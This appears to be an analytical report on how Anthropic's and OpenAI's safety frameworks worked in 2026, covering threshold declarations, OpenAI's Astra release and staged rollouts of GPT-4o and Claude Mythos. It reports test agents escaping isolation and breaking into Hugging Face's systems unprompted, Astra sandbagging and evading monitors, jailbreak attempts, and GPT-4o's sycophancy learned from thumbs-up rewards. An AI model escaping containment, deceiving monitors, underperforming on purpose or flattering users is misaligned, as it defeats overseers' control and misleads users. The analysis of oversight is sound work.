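On November 2, 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the AI research threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, notes that the company also admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred.

Three days later METR published its findings. It estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, read the public evidence as showing that Anthropic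 had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On November 10 Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second amendment to the prospectus, in which the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was about the pace of the company's research rather than that single model. But if METR's suspicion about July is right, the declaration came almost four months late.

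The delay may come partly from the threshold's reliance on the pace of progress. A company can test a model before releasing it, but it can measure the pace of progress only after some progress has happened. Anthropic's definition also requires a comparison with a baseline that spans at least three generations of models. Such a threshold will tend to trigger late, when the models that caused the acceleration are already in use inside the company.

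The declaration gives some support to the argument about incentives, since Anthropic admitted to crossing a serious threshold once crossing it no longer meant an automatic pause. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had other reasons to make the declaration, whatever the policy required. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk, and it may impress investors by announcing that its AI is accelerating its own research.

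Meeting the threshold triggers some duties. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must now obtain a full outside review. But the policy doesn't require the company to stop. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerated the rate of progress, and under that version Anthropic would have needed the matching safeguards to continue. It is unclear whether it would then have declared the threshold met in November.

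### Was it a broken promise?

Outside reactions to the February rewrite ranged from GovAI's mixed review to accusations that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that a rule is not a commitment if its author can freely revise it. If he is right, Anthropic gave up very little in February, because the pause rule had never bound it.

The history of ASL-3 suggests that Habryka's argument is slightly overstated. In May 2025, Anthropic could have rewritten the policy to avoid the safeguards altogether. Instead, it narrowed the security standard and put the other safeguards in place. Changing the text required the board's approval and a public explanation, which seems to have been enough to hold the company to a rule it could follow without giving up too much. Habryka's argument is much more convincing for the pause, because keeping that rule could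 have meant losing the company's position in the industry, a much greater loss than the embarrassment of announcing a change.

Anthropic answers the charge of a broken promise by saying that it had always called the policy a "living document", that it followed its own procedure for changing it, and that it made the change before reaching the levels at issue. All of this is accurate, but a promise can also influence people who never read that procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another. Some of them presumably had the pause in mind. They decided to join before the company had to keep its promise, like the people in Kydland and Prescott's example who build houses on the flood plain because they expect a levee.

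The procedural defence also has a drawback for Anthropic, since the same procedure could remove any promise in version 3.0. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has criticised the rewrite for damaging trust in the company, though in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he credits Anthropic with bold stands and a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". Under the new policy, readers have to trust the executives' judgment about risk where the old policy gave them a rule, and the rewrite is evidence of how those executives treat rules that become hard to keep.

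A defender could reply that if Anthropic already knew it wouldn't pause alone, keeping that promise in the text would have misled governments and employees. Changing the text early also gave legislators time to write a rule that would bind every developer. This is a good argument for announcing the change, but not for rejecting a narrower limit, such as a pause of up to 90 days whenever the company crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. A delay of that length would have hurt the company, but it wouldn't have let careless competitors take over the industry.

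### What the fixed limits changed

The policy's clearest effect was on work Anthropic could do by itself. Anthropic had a filter ready when it needed one, and accepted the cost of running it on a model that might have been harmless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and several governments later made such documents compulsory. Other companies would probably have written something eventually, but the speed suggests that Anthropic's policy influenced them.

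The policy did much less to slow the company down. Anthropic has never reported pausing because its safeguards fell short of the policy. The thresholds also didn't alarm governments as Anthropic had hoped. A model that had definitely crossed one might have, but Anthropic could only tell governments that it wasn't sure whether a model had.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No threshold in the policy required the pause. Since April, the policy had stated explicitly that the company could pause in circumstances its commitments didn't cover. Its executives used that freedom, and they can also end the pause at their own discretion. Amodei still considers halting the development of AI "both infeasible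 and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has promised a framework for the pace of its development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

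## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

No model had clearly triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company removed it. OpenAI still had a comparable promise in August 2026, when it began to suspect that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the highest level in its safety framework. It stopped part of the work on Astra, added safeguards, and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the suspicion. Between the announcement and the release, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

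### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

A model at the High level makes an existing danger considerably worse, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI had to secure such a model during development and could release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

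A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Such a model could do damage before its release, so OpenAI also required adequate safeguards during development.

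The framework left open what those safeguards would be. It described security controls for the High level in some detail but none for Critical. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Under this wording, the halt would end once OpenAI had written down what was needed, although the separate requirement for adequate safeguards during development would still apply. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

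Applying the threshold also requires judgment. OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests, but a high score only indicates that a model may have reached a threshold. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", much as in xAI's later policy. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 text clearer than its predecessor, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it said little about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

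### Who decides

A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and chair. He also makes every final decision, including whether to accept a remaining risk. He can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

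Changes to the framework go through the same process. The person who decides whether a model meets the rule therefore also decides whether to change the rule, unless the board steps in. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin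 (2026) counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

Astra played no part in this, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. The most serious incident of the summer therefore happened below the framework's threshold for a halt. The framework's entry for High cybersecurity already warned that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment", but it isn't obvious that a test counts as deployment.

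OpenAI already had monitors that could read a model's reasoning and actions, but they weren't running on the model that broke out. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, large training runs and its staff's everyday use of its best models, and had not covered all other runs in which a model could use tools.

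OpenAI allocated its controls according to a forecast of danger, and the forecast was wrong. A rule requiring a monitor on every run with tools wouldn't have depended on the forecast. The failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank were different, because people there changed a measurement after it had become inconvenient.

### What the new monitoring costs

OpenAI adopted roughly that rule in August. Small detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Since August 7, the monitoring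 has also covered all other internal use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing used to run a model. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because OpenAI also uses computing power for unmonitored inference and for the part of training that adjusts the model. If monitored inference made up half of the total, the monitors would add 10 percent to the total.

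That is burdensome, but much less so than stopping work, so weaker evidence of danger can justify it, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern, since it extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra but paused only some of the work on it.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and the company stops many research runs |
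| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 18 | It reports a two-week training pause, says its largest planned run is still on hold, and announces a rewrite of the framework |
| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

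Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Fairly soon, it allowed code execution again with tighter restrictions, and then checked each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Astra being at the Critical level. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company trying to hide the result, or to retest until the score improved, would not have published it the next day.

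The pause that OpenAI announced on August 7 covered only activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of these activities were still paused, but some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under the new controls. OpenAI moved its safety research to the secure environments first.

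OpenAI held back for more than two weeks its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. In the meantime, it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the framework does not account for all of the slowdown. An OpenAI engineer had already said at the Black Hat security conference, in the days before the August 7 announcement, that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The suspicion about Astra separately led to the strictest level of security, extra monitoring, and a pause in work that fell short of the new controls. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much these measures delayed Astra, because the company had never announced a release date.

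### The finding and the release

By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In trials led by experts, it also took over a computer through a well-defended browser and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

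The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and these published examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have used that word to argue that Astra was still at the High level, but it classified the model as Critical. That decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, but it also advertised how capable the model is.

OpenAI said its safeguards had to address two dangers: people using Astra for attacks, and Astra attacking something without permission. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside the test, such requests also have to get past separate filters. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

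OpenAI tested the danger from the model itself with a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in. Testers assigned extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI also monitors how Astra uses tools when working for customers. The monitor can stop a task automatically, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most users got Astra without its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI gave those first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for people defending computer systems.

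OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports results that weaken the case for release. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI points out that testers had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests. That is reassuring about its intentions, but monitors are needed in case the developer has misjudged those intentions. Astra's ability to underperform unnoticed also makes a perfect score on the bait test a little less convincing.

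OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Under the framework, it was supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and set a minimum level. Neither of the September announcements gives a minimum refusal rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5 percent is enough, although it is better than 59 percent.

### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

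The first outside accounts came on August 7, before OpenAI had explained which training continued. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, and Constantin wrote that OpenAI's steps followed the framework's rules for a model this capable.

A strict reader could object that development of Astra never fully stopped. The framework also required extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI plainly thought Astra might already be there, but it hadn't yet published a Critical standard. If the halt clause applied from that day, all further development should have waited until such a standard existed.

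OpenAI has two good answers. First, the halt clause is in the entry for models that have reached Critical, and the company didn't make that finding until around September 1. Second, its August announcements listed stricter requirements for Astra, and a halt ends once requirements are written down. Whether a list in a blog post counts as a standard is debatable, but the framework doesn't rule it out.

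OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the clause, partly because the clause required so little. It had expected to update the framework first, and it did not. The expectation wasn't a promise, but it mattered because OpenAI would have used the update to settle the Critical safeguards before it had a model that needed them.

In February 2026, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly California's AI safety law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI rejected the accusation. Since May, the company's official framework under that law has been its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that partly overlaps with the older one. So even a clear breach of the halt clause wouldn't necessarily have been illegal.

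### The case that the rule worked

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold more than a year before it tested Astra and used the same definition in August and September 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its definition of automated AI research twice in the months before it declared that threshold met. OpenAI also acted before it was sure, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

The written threshold gave the people running the tests something definite to report. "We cannot rule out Critical" was enough to bring in stricter security and universal monitoring of the model within a day or so. Without a written threshold, the same results might have led to a long argument about whether Astra was so different from the previous model. Staff also knew beforehand that safeguards would be a condition of release. Under the framework, they were to start on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross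 a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, and most of the work was finished when the finding came.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible guide for future cases. In a comment quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim is to give developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not to impose a fixed delay. A halt that ends when the safeguards are ready fits that aim better than one that ends on a set date.

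### The case that judgment replaced it

The other view focuses on the timing. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so Astra was never officially both too capable and inadequately protected. During the weeks when it might have been both, its label was "cannot rule out", and it is unclear what the halt clause requires in that case. This may not have been deliberate, since the evidence took time to collect. But a formal finding can't stop a company that makes it only once it is ready to proceed.

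The framework also did not determine how long the pauses would last. OpenAI wrote the new security requirements while the work was on hold and then decided when it had met them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained the pause by writing that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety, a standard that depends on the company's judgment. OpenAI paused its most capable models again when an agent in training got past its isolation on September 20, and that pause did not involve a capability threshold either.

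Discretion worked fairly well on these occasions. OpenAI stopped expensive work soon after a serious incident, while preparing, like Anthropic, to sell shares to the public. Days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but he told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the executives had a direct reason to pause that came from their staff rather than from the framework. Freedman expected that how long and how strong such efforts are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from the inside.

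The two views can be reconciled. The rule required OpenAI to respond to Astra and set out roughly what the response should cover, while the company's executives decided how much work to stop and when the safeguards were good enough. Those decisions are the most vulnerable to pressure from a rival's launch date, and the framework did little to protect them.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

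In the same month, a public argument began over who did the measuring at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

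"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement. Constantin (2026) added the statement to the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* a day later. The company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story, and Constantin conceded that the original article should have included a request for comment.

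Both sides agree that different people handle different dangers. They disagree about whether those people still make up one team, and an outsider can't settle that by knowing who reports to whom. The question matters because some risks involve several specialties at once. The July break-in involved hacking ability, a model doing what nobody had asked, and a gap in monitoring, and a specialist in any one of these could have missed the combination. At Credit Suisse, nobody was responsible for the bank's total exposure to Archegos. OpenAI's arrangement is less fragmented than the bank's because it has a single head of safety and an advisory group that considers all the areas together.

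OpenAI had also lost experienced people. Axios reports that recent departures included Johannes Heidecke, its former head of safety systems, and three others with senior roles in safety or ethics. Losing such people weakens a framework that relies on judgment at every important step more than it weakens one that relies on scores.

### Rewriting the framework at the threshold

OpenAI's reason for the rewrite was that models were now reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the framework in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This reason has some merit, because the summer had shown that even a model below the Critical level can do harm during testing, before any decision about release. A framework built mainly around capability thresholds and releases handles such cases badly.

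But the text had already become less mechanical since 2023. In the first version, OpenAI gave each model a risk score after applying its safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or lower, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced the scores with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI called its earlier practice of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses every test question may still answer when someone finds a way around its safeguards. Still, anyone who knew a model's score could tell whether the first version allowed its release.

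OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18 but released Astra two weeks later under the old framework, so the new text can't have relaxed the rule for that launch. This counts in OpenAI's favour, although the timing invites the same suspicion as Anthropic's changes to its thresholds. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, the sequence resembles the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended for changes to rules. But the delay covers only the first launch, and later models may benefit from whatever OpenAI decides to loosen.

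OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, is the clearest sign of the rewrite's direction. It argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

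This would fix one weakness of the old text, because the requirement would apply to every such run, whether or not anyone expected the model to be dangerous. Like the written cases Anthropic adopted in 2024, it would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue, but its strictness would depend on the person who decides whether to accept the argument. If that person is still the chief executive, the new framework will require justification for more decisions without changing who judges it. OpenAI has separately promised proposals for pacing the whole industry, which could bring in other judges.

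OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework by early December 2026. In early November, the newest entries on its *Safety* page included GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI's system for stopping AI workloads, but no replacement for the April 2025 framework. That framework presumably still applies, and it contains no standard for the Critical level.

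## Releasing in stages: GPT-4o and Claude Mythos

OpenAI released Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in stages. In a staged rollout, users can reveal faults that the company's own tests missed, and the damage stays small because few people have the system. The method failed in April 2025, when OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group and then released a version that it had to withdraw within days. Anthropic moved more slowly with its Mythos models in 2026, releasing one to the public about three and a half months after its own staff got access.

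### How many users it takes to find a fault

If a fault affects one user in 10,000 at random, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* users is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Users | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

This fault will probably not appear in a trial with 1,000 users, but it will almost certainly appear in one with 100,000. Suppose the company expands from 1,000 users to 10,000, then 100,000, then 100 million, and withdraws the system if anyone has hit the fault by the end of a stage. On average, the fault would affect about five people. If the company launched to all 100 million at once, the fault would affect about 10,000.

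This assumes that the company hears about every case. If only one affected user in ten reports the fault, a trial with 10,000 users has less than a 10 percent chance of producing a report. The fault may also resemble ordinary complaints. Suppose one user in 1,000 complains anyway, and the fault adds one more complaint per 10,000 users. Among 10,000 users, the company would expect 11 complaints instead of 10, but the number typically varies by about three through chance. The increase would stand out clearly only with about a million users, when the company would expect 1,100 complaints instead of 1,000.

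A clean trial also can't rule out rare faults. If none of 10,000 users has a problem, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 3 users in 10,000. In a service with 500 million users, that could still mean about 150,000 cases.

### Harms that staging misses

Some dangers are too rare for any early stage to reveal. If one user in ten million would try to build a weapon, a stage with 100,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. Admitting only vetted users makes the stage safer but less informative, because the company excludes the people most likely to misuse the system.

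Other harms take too long to appear. A user may become dependent on a chatbot over several months, and a one-week stage won't detect this however many people take part. The company could make each stage longer, but a model may be out of date before a six-month stage ends.

Detecting irreversible harm doesn't help the people it has already hurt. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, for example, withdrawing the model doesn't remove the pathogen. For such harms, a company has to rely on tests and safeguards that come before the first stage. Staging works best for faults that are fairly common, appear quickly and disappear when the company restores the old version. The fault in the GPT-4o update was roughly of this kind, but OpenAI still missed it in its trial.

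### What OpenAI's tests missed

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

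OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. None of these launch-blocking tests covered sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

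Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good test results and launched because the trial users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably have given the same result, because OpenAI judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". Adding more evaluators with the same quirks doesn't remove the error. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

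### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI began the full release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day, which left little time to check for problems partway through. It then monitored the model for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account mentions a kill threshold, such as a number of complaints that would trigger a withdrawal.

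ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1 percent of them over that weekend, up to five million people would have tried it, more than enough to reveal a common fault without exposing the other 99 percent to it. But the company might have needed to tell users what had changed. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

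Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

The testers' judgment did better than the measurements here, though Grove and Meehl rarely found experts outperforming formulas. But the formulas in their studies predicted the outcome that mattered, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, while OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users were pleased. This is also only one case, and if the testers feel uneasy about most updates, including harmless ones, their unease is much weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight.

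OpenAI required the model to pass quantitative tests before release, but passing them didn't oblige the company to launch. It chose to set the testers' doubts aside. A better arrangement would let testers delay a launch but not approve one that had failed the quantitative tests. Delaying a personality update does little harm, so even weak evidence of a serious fault can justify it. OpenAI's new rule is a step in this direction, but it doesn't specify how many testers must object or who decides whether their objection is good enough.

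### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic couldn't safely use a public trial to find out how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was, because a single successful attack might do lasting damage. It held a 24-hour internal review, its first for any model, before giving its staff wide access to an early version on February 24, 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and turn them into working attacks by itself.

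On April 7 the company announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

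Anthropic's safety framework required none of this. The framework's four capability thresholds don't include hacking, and the company stated that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its executives chose the restriction for this model, as they later chose the pause of November 2026.

To limit risk, an exposure cap also relies on the company's ability to keep other people out. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

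In late April Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations with access to Claude Mythos from about 50 to 120. The White House objected, partly over possible misuse and partly because it feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use. "Compute is not a constraint," the company replied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

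On June 2, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government, Anthropic went beyond its April plan and added about 150 organisations. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements.

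### Does selective access favour the chosen firms?

Under this arrangement Anthropic decided which companies could repair their software first. A large bank on the list could find its flaws months before a smaller competitor. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, gained experience with a tool their rivals couldn't buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the members added in the second round, so outsiders couldn't check those choices. The Financial Times identified two of them as NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

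Anthropic defends its choices by arguing that billions of people depend on a fairly small amount of shared software. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits, including the customers of firms that weren't chosen. Anthropic restricted the preview to defensive security work, so partners weren't supposed to use it to build better products. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

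This is a good reply for organisations whose code other people rely on, but a weaker one for a bank that mainly protects itself. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic alone should choose who gets access. In June, when about 200 organisations had such tools, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them. In October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. An application process with published criteria answers much of the objection, but it came six months after the first partners got the model.

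### The safeguards that ended the wait

In April Anthropic had said that before a general release it needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it would try them first on a less dangerous model. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with new filters against hacking requests.

This made up for a weakness of Project Glasswing as a trial. The partners were trusted defenders with no reason to attack the safeguards, whereas some members of the public would certainly try. But Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing its hacking ability during training, so serious criminals had less to gain from getting past its filters.

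On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, and said its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic says its classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers those requests instead. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to the existing partners.

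Bug bounty participants had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, and found none. If each hour has the same chance of success, that result is still compatible with an average of one success every 330 hours or so, and a public launch will bring far more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

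### Did Anthropic write the conditions beforehand?

Anthropic announced the order of the stages in April and kept to it. Selected defenders came first, then a test of the safeguards on a weaker model, then the public. Anthropic didn't publish a date, a required test result, or a rule about who would judge the safeguards, and it chose the criteria for each new group of partners as the release progressed.

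As a result, outsiders couldn't tell how close the release was, even from Anthropic's statements. On May 28 the company expected to bring models of this class to all customers "in the coming weeks". On June 2 it wrote that it needed highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop", but it had them a week later.

The June 2 post, which described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, suggests one way to reconcile these statements. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, since they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry and some harmless programming requests. Anthropic said it accepted this to release the model sooner. That was a reasonable trade, because it inconvenienced customers but made nobody less safe. But it also means the company set its standard for adequate safeguards close to the launch,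 when it had the most reason to be lenient.

The condition also didn't match the purpose of the first stage, which was to give defenders time to repair their software. By June, Anthropic considered checking, reporting and patching flaws to be the bottleneck. A condition based on that purpose would have required the partners to patch a certain share of the serious flaws before the public got the model.

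### What the delay cost

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. He was answering a critic, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and nobody can measure what Anthropic would have earned by launching earlier. Limited computing power may have held back its sales anyway. When Fable 5 launched, the company planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once capacity allowed.

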